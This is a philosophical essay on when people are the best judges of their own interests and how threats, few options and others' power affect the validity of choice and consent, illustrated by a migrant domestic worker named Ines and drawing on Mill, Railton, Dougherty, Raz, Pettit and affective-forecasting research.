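This is an argument for evidential authority, and it is weaker about the future than about the present. Ines has never run a restaurant or looked for work without a visa. Mill recognised this limit in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), where he made an exception for people who bind themselves irrevocably for a long time. He thought the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement holds only when the judgement rests on actual experience, especially present experience, and not when she decides in advance and can't change her mind after experience has gone against her. The claim about concern has exceptions too. Hill's deferential wife cares more about her husband's comfort than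 her own, and a smoker of twenty may care less about himself at sixty than his mother does.

Mill also had an argument for letting people choose for themselves that doesn't depend on their being good judges of their own interests. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only in making choices, so someone who lets others choose his life for him never develops these abilities. He also thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "not because it is the best in itself ...".

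If a guardian loved Ines and knew exactly how each of her options would turn out, Mill's argument from knowledge and concern would favour letting the guardian decide. Mill's argument from the value of choosing would still count against it, because Ines would get less practice at running her life and the life would be less her own. This second argument matters more for some decisions than for others, since Ines would lose very little of what Mill valued if the guardian chose her blood-pressure tablets but a lot if he chose her occupation.

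### What there is to know

How much Ines knows about her interests depends on what interests are. According to *hedonism*, a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. Ines is an excellent judge of how she feels now, but believing that her life is pleasant doesn't make it so, and her authority under hedonism is therefore only evidential.

A *desire theory* holds that things are good for a person because she wants them. The restaurant would then be good for Ines because she wants it. Of the usual theories, this one comes closest to giving an ordinary person constitutive authority, but the authority lies in her wants, not in her judgements about them. She could believe that she wants to run a restaurant when she actually wants her mother to be proud of her. Also, not everything a person wants can count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines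 meeting a stranger with a serious illness and wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's own life, but a person doesn't get to decide which of her desires those are.

People also want things because they are misinformed. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk will make him feel worse. If he knew all this, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. In "Facts and Values" (1986), Railton proposes that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about himself and his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie's good still depends on his own wants,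 since no outside standard determines what his informed self cares about. But the constitutive authority belongs to a hypothetical, informed Lonnie. The actual Lonnie has only evidential authority, and a nurse has more of it about what he should drink.

In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could be the informed adviser. The adviser would need to know what it is like to live each possible life, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. For example, an Amish woman may have no idea what else the world offers, and someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience hers as she does. The adviser could live the lives one at a time, forget each, and remember them all at the end, but it is unclear why his reaction to remembering them all at once should determine what is good for him. Sobel adds that the adviser might regard an ordinary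 life as ordinary people regard severe brain damage, and want his actual self dead. Railton can answer that the adviser must say what he would want if he were about to become his actual self again. That removes some of the adviser's contempt, but it doesn't help him know what the Amish woman's life is like for her.

Rosati objects in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that taking in so much information could change a person's character, and then it is unclear why the wants of her fully informed self should matter to her. If knowing everything made Ines bored by food, the informed Ines would tell her to forget the restaurant. The actual Ines could reasonably reply that this is advice for somebody else. She couldn't reply that way when her cousin tells her what fridges cost, because that information bears on a project she still cares about. So information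 can correct a person's view of her own good even if no fully informed version of her has the final word. The objections also count against a support worker's claim that Ines would agree if she had seen what he has seen. She might agree, but perhaps only because seeing it had changed what she cares about.

In "Subjectivism without Desire" (2012), Dale Dorsey argues that something is good for a person if she would judge it good for her once her judgements about her good were coherent and complete. This is nearly constitutive authority as defined at the beginning, except that her judgements must first meet those two conditions. Ines may think both that no amount of money is worth ruining her health for and that a third year is worth it, although she expects it to ruin her health. She can't coherently keep both judgements, so she may be wrong about the third year.

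Dorsey also noted, in "Preferences, Welfare, and the Status-Quo Bias" (2010), that people come to prefer what they are likely to get, which causes trouble for any theory that gives preferences authority over welfare. If what is good for Ines depends on what she wants, and she gradually stops wanting days off, her employer seems to harm her less each year by refusing them. Appealing to her judgements instead doesn't obviously help, because she could also stop judging that she needs days off. But adapting isn't always a mistake. A singer who loses her hearing and takes up pottery has found something that is good for her now, and it would be odd to discount her love of it because she came to it after a loss. Adaptive preferences therefore need separate examination.

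An *objective list theory* holds that some things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, Ines has only evidential authority about most of her good, and her doctor may have more of that authority than she does when it comes to her health. Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician who wants only to count blades of grass in parks. A desire theorist has to say that counting grass is good for him, while an objective list theorist can say that he is wasting his life. An objective list theorist can still accept that Ines made the restaurant part of her good by adopting it as an aim, but only if the aim was already worthwhile.

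### Predicting one's own feelings

On nearly all these theories, it matters how Ines will feel later, although someone who wants a restaurant for its own sake may care less about that than a hedonist thinks she should. Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings *affective forecasts*. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a research review, reports that people predict very accurately whether something will make them feel good or bad. Their common error is to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings, which is called the *impact bias*. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) attribute it partly to *focalism*. For example, football fans imagining a win think only about the game and forget the deadlines and other events that will occupy them afterwards.

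In *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin who had not yet faced a tenure decision predicted how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, if they got tenure and if they didn't. Another 47 people who had received tenure there in the previous ten years, and 20 who had failed to get it, reported how happy they were. For the first five years after the decision, the forecasters expected to average 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it, but people in that period reported 5.24 and 4.71. The actual gap was about half a point, compared with the two and a half points the forecasters expected. Their forecasts for the next five years were roughly right.

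The 4.71 average comes from only seven people. The forecasts and the outcomes also came from different people, and Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that those who cared least about tenure may have been the most likely to be denied it and the least upset when they were. So they ran another study that followed the same people. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them again a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had predicted that their happiness would be 4.07 if George Bush won, but they reported 5.33. They also thought better of Bush than they had expected to, although he hadn't yet taken office.

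Gilbert and colleagues explain this with a "psychological immune system". People find reasons why a loss wasn't so bad, but they don't notice themselves doing it, so their predictions don't allow for it. This would explain why the error was much larger for bad events than for good ones in their first three studies. Students who had never been through a break-up expected to be much less happy two months after one than recently separated students actually were. Single students predicted quite accurately how happy they would be in a relationship. Ines may be roughly right about how pleased she would be with a restaurant, but overestimate how long she would grieve if it failed. She may also overestimate how long she would be miserable if she left her job, which would favour staying.

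Part of the bias may come from the way researchers ask their questions. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, asked 394 students before the 2008 American presidential election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Some students predicted how happy they would feel in general and others how happy they would feel *about* the result, but the two groups' predictions were almost the same. A few days after the election, the researchers asked some students how happy they were in general and others how happy they were with the result. Supporters of both candidates had overestimated the effect on their general happiness. But John McCain's supporters were about as unhappy with the result as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier with it. The correlation between predicted and later happiness was 0.89 for students who reported their feelings about the election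 and 0.30 for those who reported their feelings in general.

In a follow-up with 200 students, at least three-quarters of those who answered the general question had taken it to be about the election, so people in such studies may predict one thing and report another. Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. Participants overestimated how they would feel in general after a delay by 0.80 standard deviations, a large error. For feelings about the event straight after it happened, the average error was almost zero (−0.01). For feelings about the event after a delay, it was 0.37, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or more than twice as large. This last figure is the most relevant to Ines if she wonders how she will feel about a failed restaurant a year later.

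Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the reanalysis left out many studies that contradicted it, miscoded some of those it included, and combined experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine's group answered that removing or recoding the disputed results doesn't change the pattern. The two sides disagree mainly about how large the bias is and what causes it. Even on Levine's evidence, people overestimate how much one event will affect their lives in general. But they predict how they will feel when they think about the event more accurately than the tenure study suggests. Someone who dreads the pain of thinking about it isn't mistaken if that pain turns out to be severe but infrequent.

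In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck and colleagues (2026) had 209 people predict their feelings for the coming week and for each following day, and rate their feelings nine times a day. Another 69 people kept a diary for two weeks, in which they named an unpleasant event they expected each day, predicted how it would feel, and rated it in the evening. Participants could tell which days and events would feel better or worse than usual, and their errors about the exact level were small. This supports Mill's view that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances. If Ines says that Saturday's dinner party will be dreadful, the agency should believe her, but she has had far less practice at predicting how she would feel after leaving the country.

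### Judging a life from outside

The agency's staff have to predict feelings too, but someone else's. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested how well outsiders do this. They compared 49 people whose kidneys had failed with 49 healthy people similar in age, sex, race and education. The patients spent about three hours, three times a week, on a machine that filtered their blood. Everyone carried a pocket computer for a week. When it beeped, at random times, they rated their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

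The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the healthy people guessed that their mood would average −0.38 if they were on dialysis. They were wrong even about whether their lives would be more pleasant than unpleasant, which people usually get right. The patients also remembered their week accurately, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it had been.

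The patients judged their actual lives very well, but they overestimated how good their mood would have been if they had never had kidney disease. They thought it would have averaged 1.16, which is well above what the healthy people recorded. They seem not to have realised how far they had adapted.

Riis and colleagues could not rule out that illness had lowered the patients' standards, leading them to call a mood "very pleasant" when a healthy person would have called it only slightly pleasant. They doubted this, because related studies had found the same gap with scales that leave less room for interpretation. Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part, which could have made the group unusually cheerful. But most of those who declined answered a short questionnaire, and their average was 0.74.

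A relative who wants to refuse dialysis for a patient because she herself would hate living on it is making the kind of guess that the healthy people got badly wrong. A support worker who has never lived in an employer's house may imagine that Ines's evenings are far worse than they are. If he has listened to a hundred live-in workers, he has much better evidence than his imagination. Ines knows what her evenings are like, but she may overestimate how good life in another job would be, just as the patients overestimated life without kidney disease.

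A person can be in a good mood even when something is wrong. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed people for six months after a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Patients adapted if the colostomy was permanent but not if it might be reversed. Ines is counting the months until she can leave, so she may feel worse than a woman who expects to do the same job for life. It would be absurd to conclude that the agency should take away her hope of leaving.

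Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) discuss the resulting problem for public policy in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*. *Experience utility* is how people feel as they live through something, and *decision utility* is the value their choices place on it. People would give up a great deal to avoid losing their kidneys, although they may feel nearly as well afterwards as before. A government that considered only moods would have little reason to prevent kidney disease, as long as dialysis kept people alive. A hedonist may accept this and say that people fear illness too much. Someone who thinks well-being includes satisfied desires or objective goods can reply that the patients have lost something, such as the freedom to travel or to eat what they like, and that their only mistake was about how sad this would make them.

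### Testing whether someone can decide

Courts and hospitals don't test people's forecasts before letting them decide. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, instead asks whether a person is able to make a particular decision when she needs to make it. She is unable to do so if she can't do one of the following:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision, including what is likely to happen if she decides one way or the other;
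2. retain that information, if only for long enough to decide;
3. use or weigh it in reaching a decision;
4. communicate her decision by any means.

The inability must also come from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. Everyone has to assume she has capacity until someone shows she lacks it, and an unwise decision isn't enough.

An English case from before the Act shows how much error such a test allows. In 1993, a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed that he had had a great career in medicine. The surgeon put the patient's chance of surviving without the amputation at about 15 per cent. The judge found that the patient understood the information about his foot, believed it and had weighed it, so the decision was his. He survived with both feet, but that doesn't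 show that he had estimated the odds better than the surgeon, and the judge didn't need to think that he had.

The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum reported in 1995, tested whether 498 people understood information about treatment, appreciated that it applied to them, and could reason with it. Half were hospital patients with schizophrenia, major depression or heart disease, and half were matched healthy people from the community. About half of the patients with schizophrenia did badly on at least one measure, as did about a quarter of those with depression and an eighth of those with heart disease. The rest of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on every measure, so a diagnosis is a poor substitute for a test. Patients who did badly on one measure also did not always do badly on the others. For example, a patient who could explain what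 a drug does for schizophrenia but denied having the illness would pass a test of understanding alone.

These tests detect confusion, severe memory loss and delusions that bear on the decision, but they aren't designed to detect outside pressure. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger understands the threat, remembers it, weighs it sensibly and communicates his decision. Ines would pass too, and the more carefully she weighs the visa rule, the more it affects what she decides. A tester may notice fear that leaves her unable to think, but not a threat she is thinking about clearly. He may also miss lies she has been told. If her employer has told her that workers who leave go to prison, she can reason correctly from that, and only a tester who knows the law and asks what she believes about it will find the mistake.

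An adult may pass every test of mental capacity, yet it may still be unclear whether she is choosing freely. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a case about an elderly couple whose son allegedly bullied them, the English Court of Appeal held that judges can still protect adults who have capacity but are being coerced. This power is older than the Mental Capacity Act 2005 and lies outside it.

### Error and the right to decide

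Rosamond Rhodes and James Strain have argued that mistaken affective forecasts can undermine a patient's capacity to decide. For example, a man may refuse an amputation because he is certain he could never be happy with one leg. If he is wrong, he may die because of a false belief. His doctor ought to tell him how other people have fared, and if he can't take this in at all, he may fail the ordinary test of capacity. But an ordinary tendency to exaggerate future feelings can't be enough to remove capacity, because almost everyone has it, including the relatives who would decide in his place.

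Showing that someone is often wrong about their own interests also doesn't show that anyone else would judge them better. Even on Joseph Raz's account of authority, which allows deference when it helps people act on their own reasons, the agency would have to do better than Ines. The staff may do better on some questions, such as how often employers carry out their threats, and worse on others, such as whether she can bear another winter in that house.

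Others can also improve a person's forecast without taking over the decision. Gilbert and three colleagues found in "The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice" (2009) that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man more accurately from one other woman's rating of her own date with him than from his photograph and profile. Most of them expected the profile to be more useful. The agency could introduce Ines to two or three women who left similar jobs, and she would probably learn more from them than from a leaflet or her own imagination.

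Ines might listen to them all and still make a plainly foolish choice. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, points out that humility can't always explain why others should hold back, because some choices are obviously careless to every observer. Barilan argues that human dignity still gives a competent person who chooses irrationally a claim to be left alone, but that only autonomous projects also have a claim to other people's active support. On this view, the agency needn't lend Ines money for a restaurant that is bound to fail, but it must not force her to give up the plan.

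The distinction is useful because it lets the agency act on its own judgement without imposing it on her. But Barilan's demanding standard for autonomy requires people to deliberate critically, and with others, about fundamental values and to integrate their choices into a plan of life. Someone who works from six in the morning until midnight has little time for this and few people to do it with. If the agency supported only clients who met that standard, it would turn away many of the people it exists to help.

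## What threats, few options and another's power do to a choice

Suppose that Ines judges her interests as well as anybody could, and that her wants are her own. She mentions a family that would pay her more, and her employer replies, "Stay, or lose your visa." She stays. Since she has reasoned well, anything wrong with the choice has to come from her situation, and perhaps from what her employer did by saying that.

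### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition. One person coerces another out of doing something if he means to keep her from choosing it, credibly tells her he will attach a consequence to it that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and she refrains partly to make that consequence less likely. On this definition, an employer who locks Ines in doesn't coerce her, because he leaves her nothing to choose. Some philosophers think this is too narrow, since prisons, for example, use both walls and penalties to keep people inside.

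A shopkeeper also attaches a consequence to a choice, because a customer who doesn't pay goes home without bread. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual test for telling threats from offers compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a *baseline*, which is how things would normally go for her. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, she is being threatened. If not, she is being made an offer. A robber threatens a passer-by because he will hurt her if she refuses, and she would normally have walked home unhurt. A travel agent selling a package holiday makes an offer, because a customer who refuses gets no holiday, just as on any other day.

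Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what is likely to happen or what ought to happen. He gave the example of a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and the slave surely acts under coercion. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, the recipient's preference should decide between them. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should matter only then. But if it always mattered, an electricity company would be coercing customers when it proposed to cut them off for not paying, because the customers would rather have free electricity.

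Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline in *Coercion* (1987), holding that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate her rights. It coerces her if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account gives the right answer about the slave and the electricity company, but it has more trouble when a state threatens burglars with prison. Most people would call that coercion even though they approve of it.

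Ines's employer may only mean that the immigration office will cancel her visa if she leaves. She could already predict that, so on the predictive baseline his remark is a reminder rather than a threat. The moral baseline depends on whether a worker ought to be able to change employers without losing her legal status. If she ought to, leaving would make her worse off than she is entitled to be, but the government would be responsible, and her employer merely benefits from it.

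He may instead mean that he will dismiss her, and so end her visa, unless she gives up her free Sundays. She expected to keep her job, so this is a threat on the predictive baseline. It is also a threat on the moral baseline if she has a right to those Sundays. The baselines give different results once he regularly mistreats her. Suppose he has withheld part of her wages every month for a year, and now proposes to pay her in full if she works on Sundays. This is an offer on the predictive baseline, because it is better than she expected, but a threat on the moral baseline, because he already owes her the money. On the predictive baseline, an employer could turn his threats into offers by carrying them out regularly, which is a good reason to prefer the moral baseline here.

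The moral baseline has a drawback too. Two people who agree about everything that has happened to Ines may disagree about whether anyone is coercing her, because they disagree about what immigration law ought to be. David Zimmerman suggested asking what the recipient could get if the person making the proposal weren't actively hindering her. In his example, a destitute person on an island accepts work for a pittance. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive if the employer has prevented anyone from building boats. Otherwise, it may only be exploitative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in the first case the employer coerces her by preventing the boats, not by offering the job. That seems right, and it helps identify the remedy. If Ines's employer is keeping her passport, he has to give it back, and raising her wages isn't enough.

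### The pit and the island

Ines would have few options even if her employer had said nothing. Joseph Raz held that living autonomously requires the mental ability to plan one's life, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, thinks the last condition has received too little attention.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz used two examples to explain why an autonomous life requires options. A man has fallen into a pit and can neither climb out nor call for help, though he has enough food to stay alive. His only choices are trivial ones, such as whether to eat now or a little later and whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter because a mistake could kill her, but she never gets to think about anything except escaping. Raz concluded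 that neither has an autonomous life, because people need both large and small choices, and a variety of things to choose between.

Getting what one wants is not enough to control one's life either. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall imagines someone whose life happens to suit her although she had no say in it, and someone who carefully weighs several options without realising that only the one she picks was ever available. Neither controls her life. Adding more options of the same kind does not help much. If ten more households wanted a live-in cleaner, Ines would have more employers to choose from, but she would still be a live-in cleaner.

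The man in the pit and the hounded woman have lost most of their options, but they still have the authority to make the choices that remain. Someone who finds the pit and can only lower food into it has no right to decide when the man sleeps. The hounded woman knows more about the animal that hounds her than anyone else, and a sailor who shouted instructions from a passing ship would have no right to be obeyed. Wall's paper concerns autonomy as part of a good life, and he deliberately sets aside the respect that a doctor owes to a patient who refuses treatment. A person can have very little autonomy in Wall's sense and still have a full claim to that respect.

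However, a choice between few options is poor evidence of what a person values. When the hounded woman climbs a tree, she shows only that she prefers the tree to the animal. When Ines stays, she shows that she prefers staying to losing her visa, but not that she likes her job or thinks its terms fair. Finding that out requires asking her about options she doesn't have, such as whether she would stay if she could quit without losing her visa.

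It is less clear whether it matters if a person or nature made the pit. Wall thinks philosophers usually exaggerate how much interference by other people, compared with natural obstacles, affects the value of someone's options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* interprets Raz's account as deeply relational. Wall seems right about the options, since a pit is just as hard to climb out of if a neighbour dug it. But the man inside has grounds for complaint against a neighbour and not against a landslide, and on one theory of consent this matters a great deal.

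### Deciding under duress and giving permission

A person who agrees to something often both decides what to do and permits someone else to do what would otherwise wrong her. Duress can invalidate the permission even when the decision is right. A traveller who hands her purse to a highwayman under threat has usually made the right decision, and a passer-by who forced her to refuse would not be helping her. But the purse is still hers. She can demand it back the next day, and the highwayman can't justify keeping it by saying that she gave it to him.

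Hobbes, by contrast, held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with his view that people who act out of fear still act voluntarily. The second claim is reasonable enough, since the traveller weighs her options and picks the best, but it may not follow that her agreement is valid.

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, shows that pressure alone does not invalidate consent. An unfashionable man tells a nightclub owner that unless she lets him into the VIP area, he will stop coming, which will cost the club $1,000 in profit. The club is nearly broke, so she lets him in. In a second case, he says that unless she lets him in, he will spread false rumours about the club, which will also cost it $1,000, and she again agrees. She is under the same pressure in both cases and acts just as voluntarily, but her consent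 is valid only in the first. The cases also count against the popular idea that duress invalidates consent by weakening the will.

Other explanations have similar trouble. Consent can be invalid even when the person who receives it wasn't trying to manipulate the person who gave it. In another of Dougherty's cases, an angry man knows that he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and he warns her because he is worried about her. Her consent to the pinch is still invalid. Consent can also be invalid when the threat isn't to violate the consenting person's own rights. If a terrorist says that he will set off a bomb in a distant city unless a farmer lets him pinch her, her consent is invalid, although the bomb would violate only other people's rights.

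Dougherty's own explanation, the *Complaint Principle*, is that a person's consent is normally invalid when:

1. she consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on her refusal;
2. she has a legitimate complaint against his making the penalty depend on her refusal;
3. her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives.

He adds the third condition because some complaints are irrelevant to whether consent is valid. If the man at the club had promised never to threaten the owner, even with things he had every right to do, she could complain of a broken promise when he threatened to stay away. But her consent to let him in would still be valid. The principle as a whole rests on the view that consent is for answering later complaints, so people normally can't complain about something they consented to. But someone who wrongs a person to get their consent can't then use it to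 answer their complaint.

Dougherty doesn't require the penalty to be hard to resist, whereas Wertheimer says a person acts under coercion only if she has no reasonable alternative. The difference matters when the threat is small. Bajaj and Tomlin report in *Consenting under Coercion* (2023) that Dougherty has since proposed that consent under minor duress can be partially valid.

Suppose Ines's employer threatens to report her to the immigration office for a theft she didn't commit unless she agrees to work Sundays without pay. She thinks about it and agrees, and she is right to. She has authority over what she does, so nobody should make her refuse on principle, and the support agency should respect her decision. But her agreement doesn't change what her employer may do. He still owes her wages for each of those Sundays, and she can claim them all if she gets away.

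Treating promises made under threat as not binding can hurt some victims. A hostage might want to be able to make a binding promise to pay a ransom later, because his captor would then have a reason to let him go. But if such promises were binding, kidnapping would be more profitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about blaming people for what they do under threat. The rules for judging victims affect whether it is worth threatening them.

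### When someone else makes the threat

So far, the person making the threat has also been the one asking for consent. In Dougherty's *Crockery Dilemma*, a bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop the bully, and the woman would rather lose the teapot, so she asks the bystander to smash it. The bystander seems to have her valid consent, even though she gave it only because of a threat she could complain about.

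Dougherty therefore makes an exception, the *Authorization Principle*. If someone sincerely authorises another person to act on her behalf, in circumstances that he can't control, he has her valid consent. The bully can't benefit from this exception, because if the woman could decide what he did, she would have him drop the threat. It also doesn't apply if a bully says he will smash her glasses unless she *asks* a stranger to pinch her. Asking is enough to save the glasses, so she doesn't want the stranger to pinch her, and the stranger would wrong her if he pinched her.

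Suppose the agency has promised to pursue Ines's claim for unpaid wages, and her employer says he will dismiss her if it does. She asks the agency to drop the claim. On Dougherty's account, she has released the agency from its promise, because its staff can't remove the threat and she sincerely wants them to stop. She hasn't released her employer from his debt. If consent under a threat never counted, the agency would have to pursue the claim against her wishes.

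Bajaj and Tomlin think that consent in such cases is at most partially valid if the threat is severe. They concentrate on cases in which someone will kill a woman unless she has sex with a third person. They accept that this person may act permissibly if she agrees, and that he may not if she refuses. But they argue that her agreement only weakens his duty to her, so that he still wrongs her even though he acts permissibly to save her life. They also reject Mollie Gerver's view, on which consent is valid if the person receiving it offers every option he has a duty to offer and none he has a duty not to offer. Suppose the killer demands only that the woman *consent* to sex, and the third person assures her that he won't act on it. Gerver's view then seems to imply that her consent is valid as long as he doesn't use it, which is like lending someone a car on condition that he doesn't borrow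 it. (Gerver denies this.)

Their account seems more accurate than Dougherty's about the case they care most about, because the woman does seem to have a complaint about what the third person did. It seems too severe about the teapot, and the agency doesn't appear to wrong Ines at all when it drops her claim. But on both accounts, whether the other person may act depends on the answer of the person being asked, so even someone facing death keeps the authority to say no.

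The visa rule is harder to classify because no one is threatening Ines with it. David Enoch points out that the force of "I hereby consent" depends strongly on the conditions in which someone says it. Dougherty leaves social structures aside, but suggests asking which parts of her environment a person has to accept when she consents and which she can still complain about. If every unjust rule invalidated consent, no household could hire Ines without wronging her, and she would have no work. The idea of authorisation suggests a better answer. A decent employer doesn't wrong Ines by hiring her, because he can't change the rule and, given that it exists, she sincerely wants him to hire her. An employer who threatens to use the rule against her has no such defence, because he could choose not to threaten her.

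### A master who never interferes

Suppose Ines moves to such an employer. He pays on time and has never threatened her, but he could end her stay in the country by dismissing her. If freedom is *non-interference*, she is free to do anything that neither he nor anyone else prevents. Philip Pettit and other republicans think of freedom as *non-domination*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person dominates another if he could step in at any time and impose his will on her choices, even if he rarely finds it useful to do so. Unlike the man in the pit, who has almost no options but nobody to please, Ines might have plenty of options but would have to choose among them in ways that keep her employer's favour.

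Pettit supports his view by extending an argument of Isaiah Berlin's. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Berlin treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do. He later gave this up because it implied that a slave could become free by learning to be content. A slave who stopped wanting to leave would face no obstacle to his wants, but he still couldn't leave. Berlin concluded that a person's freedom depends on which options are open to her, not just on whether she can take the one she wants.

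Pettit's argument in "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference" (2011) applies to Ines, who is choosing whether to stay or leave when her employer is able to block her leaving. She could get what she wants by adapting, that is, by coming to prefer staying. Berlin was right that this wouldn't make her free. But she could also ingratiate herself with her employer until he was happy to let her do either. Both options would then be open, so Berlin would have to call her free. Pettit thinks this is just as absurd as saying that adapting would free her, because she could still leave only if her employer liked the idea. He concludes that she is free only if both options are open whatever her employer wants.

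The two cases differ, though, because the door is still shut when Ines stops wanting to leave, whereas she really can go once she charms her employer into letting her. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of non-interference, can also count a loss of freedom in the second case, since she still can't leave *without* flattering him. That answers part of Pettit's worry, but not the part about a man so reliably kind that she needn't flatter him. Pettit, for his part, has to explain why groups of neighbours don't all dominate a person, since almost any of these groups could overpower her if they decided to.

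Whichever view of freedom is right, the employer's power affects what he can learn from Ines and whether her consent is valid. In another of Dougherty's cases, a man has a reputation for smashing the glasses of people who won't let him pinch them. If someone lets him pinch her because of this reputation, her consent is invalid, even though he has said nothing. Similarly, suppose Ines knows that her new employer dismissed his last housekeeper for refusing to work on Sundays. He asks politely whether she would mind working this Sunday, and she says she wouldn't. If she says so only to keep her job, and he has no right to dismiss her for refusing, her consent is invalid, however kindly he asked. He can't find out whether she is willing by asking if she really means it, because she has the same reason to say yes again. He would do better to state in writing that she may refuse and keep her job,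 and then ask.

The power alone doesn't invalidate her consent. If her sister is visiting on Monday and she would gladly work that Sunday to get Monday off, even without the penalty, then the penalty isn't why she agrees.

### The Stoic reply

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who had been a slave, would have said that Ines was free all along. In the *Discourses*, he imagines someone threatening to put him in chains, and answers that the man can chain his leg, but not even Zeus can overcome his power of choice. In his view, a threat works only if the person threatened judges the outcome to be bad, and nobody else can make that judgement for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the underlying ideal, happiness that doesn't depend on external conditions, from Aristotle to the Stoics.

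This explains quite well why a threat doesn't take away a person's authority to decide. Ines's employer can change what will happen if she leaves, but she still has to work out whether leaving is worth it. The claim is too strong if it covers every constraint, because drugs, terror and lack of sleep can damage judgement itself. Harry Frankfurt even thought a threat is coercive only if it produces a desire so strong that the victim will act on it whether or not she thinks it reasonable to do so.

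Stoic freedom also demands a lot. To be out of everyone's power, Ines would have to stop treating anything others can take away, such as her wages, her restaurant or her mother's company, as part of her good. She could still prefer to have these things and work for them, but she could not count losing them as a real harm. Berlin compared this to curing a wound in the leg by cutting off the leg. Her employer would benefit from this view, because a housekeeper who thinks unpaid wages do her no real harm is unlikely to protest. A Stoic can still condemn the employer as unjust, but not for making Ines's life go worse, which would be her most natural complaint.

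### Questions to ask of a case

Suppose a tenant signs away her claim for overdue repairs after her landlord says that otherwise he won't renew her lease. Somebody deciding what her signature is worth could ask:

1. What will happen if she refuses, and who will make it happen? A landlord who is selling the building anyway may only be telling her the news.
2. Is he free to make that depend on her refusal? If the law or fairness entitles her to renewal, she can complain of the condition. If it doesn't, the condition may be hard bargaining, unless he has also stopped her from renting elsewhere.
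3. Would she sign if the penalty disappeared? She might, if she is moving out in a month and doesn't care about the damp.
4. Is the person relying on her signature able to remove the penalty? The landlord is, but a lawyer whom she asks to drop the case is not.
5. Could he bring the penalty back whenever he likes? If so, her saying afterwards that she was happy to sign is weak evidence.

An answer has probably gone wrong if it becomes more favourable to the landlord because he has treated his tenants badly for years, or because this tenant has learned to be charming. It is probably also a mistake to infer from her sensible decision to sign that she has no complaint about the repairs. Inferring from her complaint that she wasn't entitled to decide is the opposite mistake, and may lead someone to stop her from signing when that is the only way to keep her home.

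## What to make of wants that the constraints have produced

The tenant who signs away her claim under pressure from her landlord still wants her damp wall repaired. But pressure that lasts for years can also change what a person wants. Suppose Ines's visa requires her to live in her employer's house. When she arrived, she longed for a flat of her own. Two years later, someone from the agency asks whether she would move out if the law allowed it, and she says no, she prefers living in. She has no penalty to fear from either answer, but the agency may still wonder whether she would give this one if she hadn't been required to live there for two years.

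### Sour grapes

Jon Elster named his study of such preferences, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour without tasting one, and stops wanting them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains that for Elster the fox's new preference is adaptive because it is caused by the fox's belief that he can't have the grapes, not by anything he has found out about them.

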